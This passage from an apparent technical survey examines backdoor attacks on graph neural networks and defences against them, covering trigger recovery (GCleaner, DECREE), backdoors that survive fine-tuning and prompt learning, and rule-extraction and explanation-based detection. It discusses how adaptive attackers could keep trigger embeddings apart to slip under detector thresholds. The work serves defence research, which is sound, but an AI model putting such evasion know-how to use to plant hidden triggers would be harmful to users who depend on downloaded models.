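Triggers placed at random worked on 82% to 100% of graphs, about as often as those placed by GNNExplainer. But unlearning them left 15% to 31% of the real attack intact, compared with 2% to 7% for GNNExplainer's triggers. Two other explainers, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, gave results close to GNNExplainer's.

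Zhang and colleagues suggest that random placement can find "a naturally occurring perturbation" that changes the prediction but does not represent the backdoor. This would explain why the triggers worked but did not help much with the repair. Part of the cause may be simpler. A randomly placed trigger sometimes overwrites the nodes that supported the correct prediction, so the graph changes class partly because that evidence is gone. Unlearning would then teach the model to classify graphs with missing nodes, which does little against a trigger placed elsewhere.

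The similarity column complicates the explanation. In three of the four attacks, the randomly placed trigger was closer to the real one than the explainer's, although it was less useful for the repair. If random placement had found only natural weaknesses, its triggers should look less like the planted ones. Either this measure misses what matters for unlearning, or the distinction between natural and planted triggers is not the main reason for the difference in repair.

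The success rate is the more important column for an inspector because it is the only one available without knowing the real trigger. With GTA, it was 100% for both placements, but the ASR after unlearning was 17.5% for one and 2.0% for the other. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a high success rate whether the search has found the backdoor.

The evidence is weaker still because the attacker's target was also the larger class, with 1,600 of the 2,000 compounds. A search that makes embeddings alike will tend to send all graphs to the same class, whichever class that is. In this test, most graphs went to the attacker's target with every attack and every explainer, which chance is unlikely to produce. But the search might end up in that class even in a clean model because the class takes up more of the embedding space.

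### Could it detect a backdoor?

GCleaner's search could serve as a detector if it reached much higher similarity in backdoored models than in clean ones. In the first table, the gap between 0.793 for the backdoored model and 0.415 for the clean one seems promising, but it was measured with triggers the experimenters already knew. The clean model responded weakly to a trigger made for another model. A search for the trigger that works best on the clean model might reach a higher similarity than 0.415.

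It could go quite high. Neural Cleanse penalises large masks, but GCleaner's loss has no size penalty. GCleaner fixes the number of nodes, but the published formulas put no limit on the features the generator gives them. The default network in the experiments was GIN, which adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Even without a backdoor, a few nodes with very large features could therefore dominate the embedding of every graph, much as (10, 0) did in the earlier example.

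A detector would therefore need a limit on the features and a threshold based on clean models. The paper and its appendices include no search on a clean model, so they give no false-alarm rate. They also give no running time, only the number of training rounds on a single desktop graphics card. Unlearning takes 30 rounds on top of those for trigger recovery, though about 10 are usually enough.

The missing experiment would not be difficult, because the graphs and networks are small. One could train 20 clean models and 20 backdoored ones, run the same search on each and compare the similarities. Even if none of the 20 clean models caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so more models would be better.

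The repair experiments give some hints about which backdoors such a detector would find most easily. GCleaner did particularly well when attackers had poisoned more than 7% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that stronger backdoors are easier to recover. A weak backdoor planted with very few examples would probably be harder to detect, as it is in images. Larger triggers were also easier to recover, whereas Neural Cleanse misses a trigger once it is as large as the changes needed to move inputs into a clean class.

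A user could instead run GCleaner on every downloaded model without first deciding whether it is backdoored. This is closer to what Zhang and colleagues intended, but they did not measure how much accuracy a clean model would lose. The user would also not learn whether the supplier can be trusted, and a remaining ASR of 7% may be too high for uses such as fraud detection, where an attacker can try many times.

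### One search for many triggers

GTA makes a different trigger for each graph, so a universal search in the input missed it. GCleaner reduced GTA's ASR to between 2.0% and 6.9% on the four datasets, even though Zhang and colleagues say they look for a "universal" trigger.

GCleaner's trigger is universal only in that all graphs share one generator. The generator takes the features of each graph's own unimportant nodes as input, so two graphs generally get different subgraphs. GTA also uses a trained generator that fits triggers to their surroundings, so GCleaner can represent the kind of trigger that GTA plants.

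The other part is that the search compares the graphs' embeddings. GTA's triggers differ in their edges and features, but their effects on the embedding are similar because the backdoored encoder has to bring them all close to the target class. If the student learns to ignore one way of reaching the target class's region, it may become less sensitive to others, including triggers that the search never produced. FeatureRE applies a related idea to images by looking for internal neurons that take nearly the same values whatever the trigger looks like.

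This also distinguishes GCleaner from the adapted search by Xi and colleagues, which likewise allowed a different trigger for each graph. That search accepted any small change that moved a graph into the class, and many such changes exist in clean models. GCleaner also requires all the altered graphs to have similar embeddings. Unrelated weaknesses in individual graphs are less likely to meet this condition, so it could in principle separate planted adaptive triggers from natural errors. But without limits on the generated features, the condition may be too easy to satisfy.

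An attacker who knows about the method could try to keep the embeddings of trigger-carrying graphs apart. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the AIDS dataset by adding a term to the attacker's training objective that penalizes similarity between these embeddings. As they increased the penalty, the attacker could no longer achieve both a high ASR and good clean accuracy. They argue that this happens because pushing the graphs away from each other also moves them away from the target class.

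The conflict is not absolute, because the embeddings only have to be on the right side of a classifier's boundary. Genuine members of a class are there without being almost identical, and an attacker could aim for only as much variety as the target class has. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since it covers one penalty on one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that, against such an attacker, the recovered trigger degrades into an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and unlearning it cannot remove the backdoor completely.

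All of these results are for graph classification. Zhang and colleagues leave open the problem of node classification, which uses a single large network instead of a set of separate graphs.

### Work since GCleaner

Most later defences for graph networks repair models or clean data without reconstructing a trigger from the model. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* keeps the teacher and student but drops trigger recovery. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean graphs, then trains the original to match that copy's attention to nodes. *GDetox*, by Sui, Zhang and colleagues, extends this type of repair to encoders without labels. *Fend for Yourself!* (2026), by Zhu, Mao and colleagues, addresses federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their graphs.

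Two other methods do recover triggers, but an inspector who has only a model and clean graphs can use neither. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* looks for trigger nodes in the training graph, removes those it identifies, and trains the classifier to stop associating them with the target label. This training also helps if the method has missed some trigger nodes. *DMGNN* (2024) takes a graph that already contains a trigger and searches for a part that produces the target label when present and restores the original label when removed.

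Outside graph learning, *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* shows what GCleaner would have to add to become a detector. Like GCleaner, its method estimates the backdoor from a network's internal representations without needing the training set, but it also decides whether there is a backdoor and which class is the target. The paper reports that the method works for various ways of inserting a trigger into an input. No graph method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same, although the field is moving quickly and one may have gone unnoticed.

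## Pre-trained graph encoders that have no classes to search

Neural Cleanse needs classes to search, and GCleaner needs a classifier's predictions. A released encoder has neither until a user adds a classifier. The operators of a model repository therefore have no list of classes to search when they screen encoders for all future users.

The encoder pre-trained on ChEMBL, for example, learned to predict the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical assay, but people use it for other tasks, such as predicting toxicity. The layer that predicted the assays is little help in detecting tampering because, as Xi and colleagues point out, an attacker can retrain it until the model is as accurate as advertised. Contrastive pre-training uses no labels, so encoders trained this way never had such a layer. It alters each graph in several ways and teaches the encoder to give versions of the same graph similar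 embeddings and different graphs dissimilar ones.

### Why the backdoor outlasts the user's training

The attack on the ChEMBL encoder moves the embeddings of molecules carrying the trigger close to those of genuine members of the target class. Suppose members of that class have an average embedding of (4, 1), a molecule from the other class has (1, 3), and adding the trigger moves this molecule to (3.8, 1.3). A simple classifier might subtract the second number from the first and choose the target class if the result is positive. The result is 3 for the target class average, −2 for the molecule without the trigger and 2.5 with it, so the trigger makes the classifier assign the molecule to the target class.

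If further training changes the rule to "first number minus 1.5 times the second", the results become 2.5, −3.5 and 1.85, and the trigger still works. Training the classifier to recognise genuine members of the class therefore preserves the backdoor.

On the toxicity task, Xi and colleagues found that universal triggers (BL-I and BL-II) carry over to other classifiers much as GTA's do. The last three columns give attack success rates.

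| Classifier | Accuracy | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 94.1% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Naïve Bayes | 95.4% | 87.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 97.4% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 94.0% |

Random forests and gradient boosting usually split the data at thresholds on single entries of the embedding. An embedding near the target class can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold, which may be why GTA does slightly worse against these classifiers. A more complex classifier might reject more triggers, but it would be hard to train on the few labels most users have.

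The backdoor also survives full fine-tuning, as the figures in the first row show. This is probably because the user's clean molecules don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the encoder's response to it. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning barely changed most of the weights in a pre-trained GNN. Their own attack lost at most 4 percentage points of ASR after fine-tuning, while older attacks lost up to 13. They used a single learning rate, so heavier fine-tuning might remove more.

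### Attaching a classifier and searching its classes

An inspector can supply the missing classes by training a classifier on top of the encoder and inspecting the two together. Xi and colleagues did this in their inspection test with the ChEMBL encoder and detected both universal triggers. However, their classifier predicted toxicity, which was also the task the attacker had targeted.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried the same approach without this advantage. They planted a backdoor in an image encoder, with a picture of the digit one from a set of house-number photographs as its target. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder and ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on each.

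| Classifier's task | Includes the target? | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | ABS score (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only through the classifier whose classes included the attacker's target, and Neural Cleanse barely detected it even then. The people running a repository don't know which task an attacker had in mind, and each classifier took between 15 minutes and an hour to train.

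The two failures are a little puzzling. If the trigger sends every image to nearly the same vector, whichever class a classifier assigns to that vector should have a shortcut. Feng and colleagues don't report how many trigger-carrying images changed class on the two unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether the backdoor had little effect there or the scanners missed it.

On graphs, the effect does appear on unrelated tasks. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrossBA, an attack on pre-training that an attacker can carry out without knowing the user's task. When Luo and colleagues tested it, between 74% and 100% of nodes carrying the trigger ended up in a single class, although the attacker could not choose which. Someone inspecting a graph encoder might therefore be able to find a backdoor by using a classifier for an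 unrelated task.

The ChEMBL encoder comes with 1,310 assays that an inspector could treat as yes-or-no questions, training a classifier for each and searching for shortcuts to each answer. At ten seconds per search, the speed assumed earlier for small molecules, the 2,620 searches would take about seven hours. False alarms would be a harder problem. Adding a certain group of atoms may be what makes a compound active in an assay, so many shortcuts would reflect real chemistry. Even if the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, the usual threshold would flag about 60 answers by chance.

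### Searching for a point where embeddings gather

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, does not use classes. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving nearly identical embeddings to inputs that carry the trigger. In their test, adding the trigger to 1,024 random photographs raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

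DECREE looks for the smallest stamp that has this effect. With the mask m and pattern Δ of Neural Cleanse, it solves

minimise |m|

subject to: average cosine similarity of the stamped images' embeddings > 0.99

The result is a single trigger for the whole encoder. DECREE divides the trigger's size by the largest possible input size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. Stamping a pattern on every image can also make a clean encoder produce similar outputs for all of them, but the pattern has to cover more of the image.

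In the paper's notation, m is the share of the original pixel that remains, so minimising m, as printed, would produce the largest possible trigger. An inspector who reimplements DECREE should minimise 1 − m.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. All three misses came from attacks that used a set of captions as the target, which spreads the embeddings out more than a single picture does. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also worked with photographs from a different dataset, and the average trigger size hardly changed when it used 50 images instead of 1,000.

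These were strong backdoors, however. For attacks with a picture as the target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%, and the usual trigger was a solid square. Changing the square from white to green more than doubled the size of the recovered trigger, from 0.037 to 0.082, which is close to the threshold. DECREE also missed two of three newer attacks, one that spread its trigger over the whole image and one with an ASR below 10%.

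Feng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about DECREE and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of trigger-carrying images apart. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each setting.

| Weight on keeping embeddings apart | ASR | Size of recovered trigger | Below the 0.1 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
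| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

They conclude that it is difficult to evade DECREE and keep a high ASR, but the table is less reassuring. If both numbers change steadily between the second and third rows, the recovered trigger reaches the threshold while the ASR is still about 87%. An attacker who can submit many inputs might also accept an ASR of 69.9%.

Later work on images has confirmed some of these limits and tried to get around them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* warns that encoder scanners can be sensitive to the choice of layer and distance measure, and that attacks which imitate clean embeddings may evade them. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks each input at the time of use instead of scanning the encoder, and needs no reference data. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision encoders that becomes active only when the user fine-tunes the model, so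 a scan of the downloaded file may miss it.

### The same search on a graph encoder

DECREE needs no labels, so its central idea also suits graph encoders. Zhang and colleagues already use a similar loss in GCleaner, but on finished classifiers. DECREE's stamped trigger is harder to transfer to graphs. In DECREE, Feng and colleagues leave out text triggers because text is discrete, and graph edges pose the same difficulty.

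CrossBA would be a good first test. It trains the encoder to place trigger-carrying graphs near one point and away from clean graphs, which is the pattern DECREE looks for. Its trigger is always a triangle of three nodes attached to a randomly chosen node, and the attack optimises only the features. An inspector could try each of the four possible three-node shapes and use gradient descent on the features alone, with no rounding needed if the features are real numbers. The trigger's placement should also matter less than usual, because the encoder has learned to respond to it at random positions.

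DECREE's 10% threshold would need to change. If trigger size were measured as the share of atoms, the threshold would miss a three-atom trigger that replaces part of an average molecule in the toxicity set, because the trigger takes up 3 of about 19 atoms, or 16%. The inspector would have to run the search on clean graph encoders to learn how large a trigger they need. The inspector would also have to restrict the features, as with GCleaner.

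Adaptive triggers are a more serious problem. The attack by Luo and colleagues generates a separate trigger for each node to steer that node towards one of several chosen embeddings. It exploits the clean encoder's existing responses and changes none of its weights. A search that allows a different trigger for every graph could therefore find a gathering point in a clean encoder. Searching for a single universal trigger would avoid some of these false alarms but could miss planted adaptive triggers.

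The encoder in this attack is identical to the clean one, so it has no backdoor by the definition used so far. Because its users are still exposed to the attack, confirming that nobody has altered an encoder does not show that it is safe to use.

### Comparing with a trusted encoder

If the original is public, as the ChEMBL encoder is, a user who obtained a copy elsewhere can compare the two files. GTA alters the weights, so a backdoored copy would differ from the original. This check can't detect a backdoor that the publisher put in the original, and it also flags harmless updates.

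Comparing outputs is less useful. GTA trains the backdoored encoder to give clean graphs nearly the same embeddings as the original does, so comparing the two on clean graphs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If a supplier claims that an encoder is an improved version of a trusted one, an inspector could search for a small pattern that makes their outputs differ sharply, although genuine improvements would also cause some differences.

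Encoders that were trained separately can't be compared vector by vector. Suppose one gives two molecules the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second pair is just the first rotated by 90 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the two molecules is 0 in both encoders. It makes more sense to run the same search on both encoders and compare the sizes of the triggers it finds, much as Xi and colleagues compared minimum perturbation costs in clean and backdoored models.

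Measuring how much clean encoders vary would take more than one trusted encoder, and training many is slow. Feng and colleagues estimate that MNTD, a detector that learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, would need 2,048 of each. At 48 hours per backdoored image encoder, training the backdoored ones alone would take 11 years on one machine. Graph encoders are often much smaller, so training them could take far less time.

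### Prompts and graph foundation models

Fine-tuning at least gives the user a chance to disturb a backdoor. Graph prompt learning leaves the encoder frozen. The user trains a small addition, called a prompt, on a few labelled examples. In one method, ProG, the prompt is a small graph joined to the input. In another, GraphPrompt, it is a vector p that rescales every node's embedding before pooling. If the readout adds up the node embeddings, the result is

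p ⊙ f(G)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Two graphs with the same embedding f(G) still have the same embedding after this step, whatever p the user learns. Rescaling therefore cannot separate graphs that a trigger has brought together. Lyu and colleagues report that CrossBA's backdoors carry over from pre-training to several prompt methods and kinds of task.

A backdoor can also come from the prompt. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) describes attacks that insert one during prompt tuning while the encoder stays frozen. An inspector who receives an encoder and a prompt from the same supplier has to examine them together.

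Graph foundation models are encoders pre-trained on graphs from several fields for use on new ones. Some also learn to match graphs with text, and classify a node by comparing its embedding with written descriptions of the classes. An inspector can attach a classifier to these models just by writing more descriptions, but an attacker can also tamper with the added text encoder. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojaning the Alignment* that attacks on the graph or the text alone mostly fail on such models, but a coordinated attack on both succeeds.

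A backdoor that works with one kind of training does not necessarily work with another. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, studied poisoned training data and found that GTA's ASR on a citation network fell from 88.8% with supervised training to 31.5% with contrastive training and 21.3% with prompt learning. The network has three classes, so neither of the two lower figures is better than chance. They also report triggers designed to work with all three kinds of training.

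Defences lag behind attacks. Lin and colleagues tested three defences, all of which remove suspicious nodes or edges from graphs, and Luo and colleagues tested only the removal of edges between dissimilar nodes. GDetox repairs encoders but does not test them for backdoors. I found no inspection method built for graph encoders when I searched preprints for ways to inspect pre-trained graph encoders and foundation models, defences for graph prompt learning, and label-free trigger inversion in graph contrastive learning. One may exist in journals or software that these searches did not cover.

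## GNNInfer and class-level explanations as ways to read rules out of a model

Neural Cleanse, GCleaner and DECREE all search for an input that has a suspicious effect. An inspector can also extract the rules a network has learned and check whether any look out of place. A rule such as "any molecule with this ring of three atoms is harmless, whatever else it contains" would be a good reason to suspect a backdoor.

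*Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduces GNNInfer, a tool that extracts rules of this kind from node classifiers. Class-level explainers are less direct because they generate a graph that gets the highest possible score for a class, and a person must then work out the rule behind it.

### Turning a graph network into an ordinary one

Each of GNNInfer's rules has the form

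graph contains structure S, and its features meet condition C ⇒ the network gives output P

GNNInfer finds these rules in five steps:

1. GNNExplainer scores the nodes and edges behind each prediction, and GNNInfer keeps those that score above 0.8.
2. A pattern-mining algorithm picks out the structures that occur most often among them.
3. For each structure, GNNInfer converts the graph network into a feed-forward network, the basic kind that takes a fixed list of numbers and passes them through its layers.
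4. Prophecy, an existing tool for feed-forward networks, infers rules from the converted network.
5. GNNInfer extends the rules to every graph that contains the structure.

The conversion works because a graph network differs from a feed-forward network only in that its connections change with the input. Take the chain P–Q–R from the first section, with features p, q and r, and the same simple network, in which each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. With the edges fixed, the two rounds become:

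| Node | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| P | p + q | 2p + 2q + r |
| Q | p + q + r | 2p + 3q + 2r |
| R | q + r | p + 2q + 2r |

With the features 1, 2 and 4, the last column gives 10, 16 and 13, as before. The adjacency matrix is gone, and the edges are now fixed weights on p, q and r. If another edge joined P to R, all three nodes would get 3p + 3q + 3r, so each structure needs its own conversion.

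The paper proves that this works for any number of layers, provided the network combines neighbours by sum, mean or maximum and its other parts are feed-forward. A mean becomes a sum weighted by fixed fractions, and a maximum is taken over a fixed list.

Suppose a one-round network computes ReLU(p + q + r − 10) for node Q and labels Q fraudulent if the result is above zero. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Prophecy runs the network on real examples and records which ReLUs are on and which are off. Each pattern corresponds to a set of inequalities, which here gives the rule "if the graph is exactly P–Q–R and p + q + r ≤ 10, Q is legitimate". A verification program called Marabou then proves the rule for all feature values, including ones absent from the data.

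This proof no longer holds when the chain is part of a larger graph. If Q has a third neighbour with the feature 5, Q's total rises from 7 to 12 and the network labels it fraudulent, although p + q + r is still below 10. GNNInfer therefore computes the first-layer total within the structure (7), the total in the full graph (12) and the difference (5). It trains a small decision tree on these numbers to predict when the rule holds. Here, the tree could learn to require a full-graph total of at most 10.

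The extended rules are only "likely" rules, based on the graphs in the dataset. Proving properties of graph networks in general is much harder. Judging by its title, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* shows that the task is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems for networks with limited-precision numbers.

### Thirteen known rules

To check whether GNNInfer finds the right rules, its developers built three networks by hand whose rules they already knew. The networks imitate breadth-first search and depth-first search, which visit the nodes of a graph in different orders, and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. Two of the paper's authors then judged whether the inferred rules were equivalent to the known ones.

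| Network | Known rules | Rules recovered | Rules that approximate the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 3 | 3 | – |
| Depth-first search | 6 | 2 | 89 |
| Bellman–Ford | 4 | 3 | 5 |

GNNInfer recovered 8 of the 13 rules and approximated the other 5. It had the most trouble with rules about all of a node's neighbours, such as "no neighbour is unvisited", and replaced them with numerical thresholds that were nearly always right. An inspector would have to read 89 of these approximations to learn what four simple rules express.

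GNNInfer also revealed a mistake in a network that had learned breadth-first search from examples. It inferred that the network marks a visited node as unvisited if one of the node's neighbours is unvisited, which is wrong because a visited node should stay visited. But the developers could recognise the mistake only because they knew the correct rule, and nobody has a complete list of correct rules for predicting toxicity or fraud.

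### Which rules look like backdoors

GNNInfer therefore uses statistics to decide whether a rule is suspicious. The rule has to pass three tests:

- It is rare. Among the training examples that contain the structure, no more than about 10% also meet the rule's feature condition.
- It almost disappears in clean data. The corresponding share in a clean test set is less than 5% of the share in the training set.
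- It overrides other rules. When an example meets the conditions of both this rule and an ordinary one, the network follows the suspicious rule at least 80% of the time on average.

Suppose a structure occurs 1,000 times in each of the training and test sets, and a rule's feature condition holds for 40 of the training occurrences and one of the test occurrences. The shares are 4% and 0.1%, so the rule passes the first two tests. If 30 of the 40 training examples also meet the conditions of an ordinary rule, and the network follows the suspicious rule in 27 of those 30, the override rate is 90% and GNNInfer treats the suspicious rule as a backdoor. It then deletes the edges of every subgraph that matches that rule.

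GNNInfer is not a way to inspect a downloaded model, because it needs the poisoned training data, which someone who receives only the model does not have. The second test compares that data with clean test data, and the earlier steps find structures and rules by running the network on training examples. With only clean graphs, the trigger would probably not be among the frequent structures, and Prophecy would not record what the network does when the trigger appears.

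### What "30 times better" measures

The abstract claims a defence success rate up to 30 times better than existing baselines. This rate is how many percentage points a defence takes off the ASR. The experiments used UGBA, the attack that poisons only a few selected nodes, on two citation networks (Cora and PubMed) and two types of GNN (GCN and GraphSAGE). The baselines were Prune, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and a variant that also discards those nodes' labels.

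| Dataset and network | ASR without defence | ASR with the better baseline | ASR with GNNInfer | Ratio of the reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 99.6% | 99.1% | 83.4% | 32 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 99.6% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 2.5 |
| PubMed, GCN | 97.2% | 95.1% | 91.4% | 2.8 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 94.2% | 92.9% | 89.3% | 3.8 |

The factor of 30 comes from one of the four settings, where GNNInfer reduced the ASR by 16.2 points and the better baseline by only 0.5. Even there, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. The baselines were also weak, since the paper notes that methods based on similarity between neighbours have difficulty with UGBA.

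GNNInfer lowered the models' clean accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The paper suggests that so much of the attack survived because the inferred rules cover only some of the cases in which the backdoor acts. It doesn't report how many clean models the three tests would flag. They could flag a clean model if its training set contains a rare but genuine kind of example that the test set lacks.

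### Running time and larger structures

For 1,000 samples, the whole rule-inference process took about four hours on a six-core desktop processor. GNNExplainer took two of those hours, at 7 to 8 seconds per graph. Finding the structures in the data took up to 20 minutes, and inferring and verifying the rules took up to 90 minutes. The conversion to a feed-forward network took less than a second. The backdoor defence added two hours.

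The largest structure in the defence experiments had three nodes and seven edges. Three nodes can have at most six directed edges between them, so the count probably includes edges from a node to itself. Matching and removing this structure alone took up to 30 minutes.

The paper gives no timings for larger structures, but the number of matches and the number of structures to convert would both grow quickly. A thousand graphs already contained several hundred thousand matches, and the developers capped the search at 100,000. There are 4 possible shapes with three nodes but 156 with six. GNNInfer avoids converting most of them by considering only frequent structures, so it could miss an attacker's trigger that is rare.

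The choice of network is limited too. Marabou can't handle the multiplications in graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, so the experiments didn't include these networks.

### Generating a graph for each class

Class-level explainers, also called model-level explainers, don't need to find a rule in existing graphs. For a class t, they look for

G* = the graph G that maximises the probability that h( f(G) ) = t

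Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, solve this by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The program starts with one node, such as a carbon atom, and adds one edge at a time, either between existing nodes or to a new one. After each step, it receives a reward with three parts:

- the probability of class t for the current graph, minus the probability that a random guess would give;
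- the average of the same quantity over ten ways of completing the graph;
- a penalty if the graph breaks a rule, for example by giving an atom too many bonds.

If the total is negative, the program undoes the step. Since the program adds whole edges, it does not need the continuous relaxation and rounding described earlier.

When Yuan and colleagues explained a classifier that recognises graphs with cycles, every graph generated for the "cyclic" class contained a cycle. When the graphs were limited to three nodes, the best one had only a 75% predicted probability of being cyclic, although no other three-node graph scored higher. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, the graphs generated for the "mutagenic" class often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which is consistent with the chemistry. But the only chemical rule applied during generation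 was the limit on bonds, so some of the molecules may not exist.

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, learn a probability for every possible edge and node type and draw graphs from these probabilities, using the Gumbel-softmax sampling described earlier. Their objective is to maximise

score for class t + μ × cos( embedding of G, average embedding of class t )

along with terms that keep the graph small and connected. The second term, weighted by μ, keeps the graph similar to real members of the class. In a test on "mutagenic", leaving it out produced graphs with much higher scores but no NO₂ at all. The average embedding comes from the training set, though an inspector could estimate it from a few clean graphs of each class.

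GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 for XGNN. Wang and Shen also could not reproduce XGNN's results on cyclic graphs. They had to train their own classifier because the code defining the original was unavailable. XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes on this classifier, and its "cyclic" graphs had an average probability of 7.6%.

*Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2025) points out that few researchers have worked on such methods for graph networks. Other examples are *PAGE* (2022), which explains each class with prototype graphs, and *GIN-Graph* (2025), which adds rules and a score for choosing valid explanations.

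### From a class graph to a trigger

The search for a class graph is close to the search for a shortcut. Both look for a small pattern that leads to class t, and can be written as maximising one of these:

class-level explanation: score of g alone − λ × size of g

shortcut search: average score of m(G, g) over clean graphs G from other classes − λ × size of g

As before, m(G, g) is the graph G with the pattern g in it. A class-level explainer tests g on its own, but a trigger has to work inside other graphs.

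This difference can be large if the network averages its node embeddings, as the classifiers in the XGNN experiments do. Suppose each node contributes one number and the network predicts class t if the average is above zero. A three-node pattern with +4 per node averages 4 on its own, so the network predicts t. When the pattern is attached to a molecule of 19 atoms that contribute −1 each, the average is (12 − 19) / 22 ≈ −0.3, so the molecule's prediction does not change. A three-node pattern with +10 per node also leads to class t on its own, but it raises the molecule's average to (30 − 19) / 22 = 0.5 and changes the prediction, so only this second pattern could be a trigger.

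Wang and Shen ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained a clean classifier to recognise four motifs, or small patterns of coloured nodes, with 99.6% accuracy. GNNInterpreter's graph for one of them, "House-X", did not match the real motif, but the classifier still assigned it to that class with probability 1. From this graph, they guessed which pattern the classifier had learned and drew eight false motifs that fitted the guess. They attached each one to 5,000 graphs that did not belong to the class. Depending on the false motif, the classifier labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs (55% to 88%) as House-X.

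A class-level explanation led to small patterns that change predictions when attached to other graphs, as a trigger does. But nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so an inspector who raised an alarm over these patterns would have been wrong. The explanation alone was also unreliable. In the same test on another motif, seven false versions of the motif fitted the guess. Six of them gave the class an average probability of about 59%, while the seventh gave 0.04%.

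The opposite problem is that the pattern may be a real feature of the class. GNNInterpreter's graph for "mutagenic" contains five NO₂ groups, and attaching such groups to a harmless molecule may really make it mutagenic. An inspector could dismiss patterns that are common in clean members of the class, much as Ex-Ray does for images. But this filter would not remove the false House-X motifs, because they do not occur in genuine members.

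The explainer could also miss a planted trigger if a legitimate pattern, such as five NO₂ groups, scores higher. Keeping the explainer's graph similar to real members of the class would not rule out the trigger, though, because a backdoored encoder gives graphs that contain it nearly the same embeddings as real members.

No published work seems to test XGNN or GNNInterpreter on a backdoored model, so their value for detection is inferred from how they work. Defenders have instead used explanations of single predictions. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022), for example, uses them to identify suspicious graphs. *DMGNN* discusses both class-level and single-prediction explanations, and uses the latter because triggers can be adaptive. GNNInterpreter can generate many different graphs for a class, but it does so without reference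 to any input, so it can't represent a trigger that depends on the graph it will be attached to.

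## Checking the graphs instead of the model

A defender can also look for the trigger in the graphs themselves, whether training examples or incoming inputs. Someone who has only a pre-trained model can use only those of these methods that work on incoming graphs.

Triggers are hard to find by shape alone. In their 2020 attack paper, Zhang, Jia and colleagues searched for unusually dense subgraphs and detected at most 13% of the triggers, according to *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024). Most detectors for graph classifiers instead measure how strongly a prediction depends on one part of the graph.

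### Fidelity

Jiang and Li first run an explainer, which scores every edge, and split the edges into important and unimportant ones. Write p for the model's confidence in its original prediction. Then

fidelity = p(whole graph) − p(graph without the important edges)

infidelity = p(whole graph) − p(important edges alone)

explainability score (ES) = fidelity − infidelity

A trigger should give a high fidelity, because the prediction collapses without it, and a low infidelity, because the trigger is enough by itself. With invented numbers for two molecules:

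| | Whole graph | Without the important edges | Important edges alone | Fidelity | Infidelity | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The confidence in the whole graph cancels out, so ES is p(important edges alone) minus p(graph without them). In the first row, ES is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86.

The defender computes ES for a small set of n clean graphs and uses the highest value as the cut-off. If incoming clean graphs resemble these, the chance that a new one scores above the cut-off is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% with 100 graphs. But a single clean graph with an unusually high ES can raise the cut-off enough that graphs with triggers go undetected.

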